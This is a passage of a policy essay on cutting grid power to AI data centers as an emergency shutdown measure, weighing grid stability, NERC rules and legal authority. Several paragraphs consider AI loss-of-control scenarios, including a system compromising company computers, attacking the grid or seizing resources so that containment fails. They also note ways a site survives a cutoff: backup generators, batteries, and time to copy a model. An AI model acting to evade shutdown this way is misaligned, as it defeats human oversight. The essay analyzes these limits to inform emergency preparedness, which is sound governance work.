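A data center's location therefore matters as much as its size. Cutting off a remote site would probably be manageable, but cutting off one in Northern Virginia could cause nearby sites to disconnect too. The four largest AI clusters together have about 3,800 MW of IT power, close to what PJM lost in July 2026. Cutting off all four at once would spread the loss over several grid operators' areas, but no one has tried anything like it.

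Reconnecting the site carries the opposite risk. If 1,000 MW of demand returns suddenly, frequency and voltage fall, so the grid operator would have to coordinate its return.

### Ramping down instead

Operators can avoid most of these problems by reducing the site's load in steps. Taking 1,000 MW off the grid over 30 minutes means removing about 33 MW a minute, or 2,000 MW an hour. PJM regularly follows changes in demand of several thousand megawatts an hour as people wake up and go to bed, so it could lower generation as fast as the site's load fell.

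The simplest way to cut the power in stages is for the company to shut down its computers one hall at a time or move them to backup generators in groups. If the company refused to help, the utility might be able to open the breakers for each of the site's transformers separately. The steps would be larger, perhaps 100 or 200 MW each, but the grid operator could let the grid settle after each one.

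A half-hour ramp-down gives the company time to save and copy its model. A company with batteries has that time anyway, so the government would give up little by cutting the power gradually. But if an AI system at the site were attacking the grid or anything else, the extra half hour could allow much more damage.

So far, NERC has put few binding duties on data centers. In January 2025, its review of the Virginia event recommended that grid operators agree with large customers on how fast they may connect and reconnect. On May 4, 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) listed seven "essential actions" for the organizations that plan and run the grid. They should:

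- collect each data center's maximum rates for increasing and decreasing its load
- find out when the site would switch to backup power
- set up direct communications with the site and issue instructions to it when necessary to prevent emergencies

The recipients had to report to NERC by August 3 but did not have to carry out the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) said the matter was urgent because large drops in load happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

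Mandatory standards are now close. According to Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), NERC's August drafts would require data centers to follow grid operators' instructions and train staff to receive those instructions by phone. Owners would also have to install equipment that records disturbances. NERC's proposals are now before FERC, as are separate proposals that PJM submitted in November, according to Patel.

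Once the standards take effect, a data center that ignored an instruction to ramp down could face penalties. But the first set won't stop sudden disconnections like those in Virginia. PJM expects NERC to add rules in 2027 on staying connected through brief disturbances, and FERC wants a plan for the next set of standards by March 1. According to Steptoe, NERC's working group had also urged limits on how fast data centers change their load, but Meier's summary of the August drafts does not mention any.

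### Arguments for cutting the power

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in December 2024 that people should seriously think about unplugging AI systems once they can improve themselves. President Trump has also suggested that AI systems could be stopped, saying that people "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The best reason to want the option of cutting power is that a breaker does not depend on the AI company's software or cooperation, so it would still work if an AI system had compromised the company's computers.

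Cutting the power is appealing partly because it is fast. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI kill switches to the emergency shutdown systems at refineries and chemical plants, which quickly halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A utility's breaker can open just as fast, but data centers have batteries and generators designed to keep them running when the grid fails.

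Getting legal authority to cut the power would also take longer than physically cutting it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut an AI system's power today. They are probably right when the danger is unrelated to the electricity supply, though governors' emergency powers may be an exception.

The argument from visibility is stronger when the target is a training cluster. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate AI through computing hardware because it is detectable, governments can deny people access to it, and a few companies control its supply. They were writing about chips, but the point about detectability also applies to electricity, because a 1,000 MW site is very hard to hide from its utility or from satellites.

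NERC's new data requests would make training sites easier to identify. In its May alert, NERC tells grid planners to ask what each data center is for, with AI training as one of the possible answers. It says they should also review a site again if its owner converts it to another use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Officials would still need other evidence to find out which model a company was training there.

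Electricity also offers fewer points of control than chips do. A conventional data center may depend on one substation, but each generator or gas pipeline gives a site another way to keep running, and a training run spread across several sites has more of these alternatives.

### Arguments against

A cutoff could hurt people who have nothing to do with the training run. The American Security Project warns that disruptions at AI data centers can spread to other critical infrastructure that depends on them. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to move many kinds of AI work around a shared system, so a company might have trouble separating one customer's training run from other customers' jobs. The harm would be smaller at a site that only trains models, and with advance warning a company could move some customers to other data centers.

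The threat of government cutoffs could also encourage AI companies to make their sites harder to cut off by installing more on-site backup power or leaving the grid entirely. Colgan and colleagues point out that backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost grid power. The threat would probably have a modest effect at first, because long waits for grid connections already give companies a stronger reason to do either. The effect could become important if companies expected cutoffs to be frequent or political.

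Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches even though it is "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Those gaps would let an official punish a company for its politics, or favor its competitors, while claiming to act on safety. Requiring written evidence of danger and a quick hearing would reduce this risk but slow a shutdown somewhat.

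The most practical objection to cutting the power is that the government could instead order the company to stop the run. The company's staff can halt a training job in minutes without cutting off other customers or disturbing the grid much, if they do it gradually. Unlike a power cut, such an order could cover every site in the run, including islanded ones, and could forbid the company to copy or use the checkpoints. Colgan and colleagues likewise think that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

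An order to the company fails if the company disobeys or has lost control of its computers. Other controls could help in those cases, such as the kill switches that Feldgoise and colleagues describe for each layer of the AI stack, the chain of hardware and software that an AI system depends on. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible ways to contain a system. It also warns that containment may not work if the system has already gained control of significant resources, and a power cut at one site would have the same weakness.

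Cutting the power would be most useful for enforcing an order that a company had ignored. Officials would need to know in advance which breakers supply the site, how much backup it has and who would shut off its generators. According to Colgan and colleagues, current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Somani and colleagues want developers to hold regular emergency exercises. An exercise that disconnected a willing company's site from the grid would show how long its batteries and generators last.
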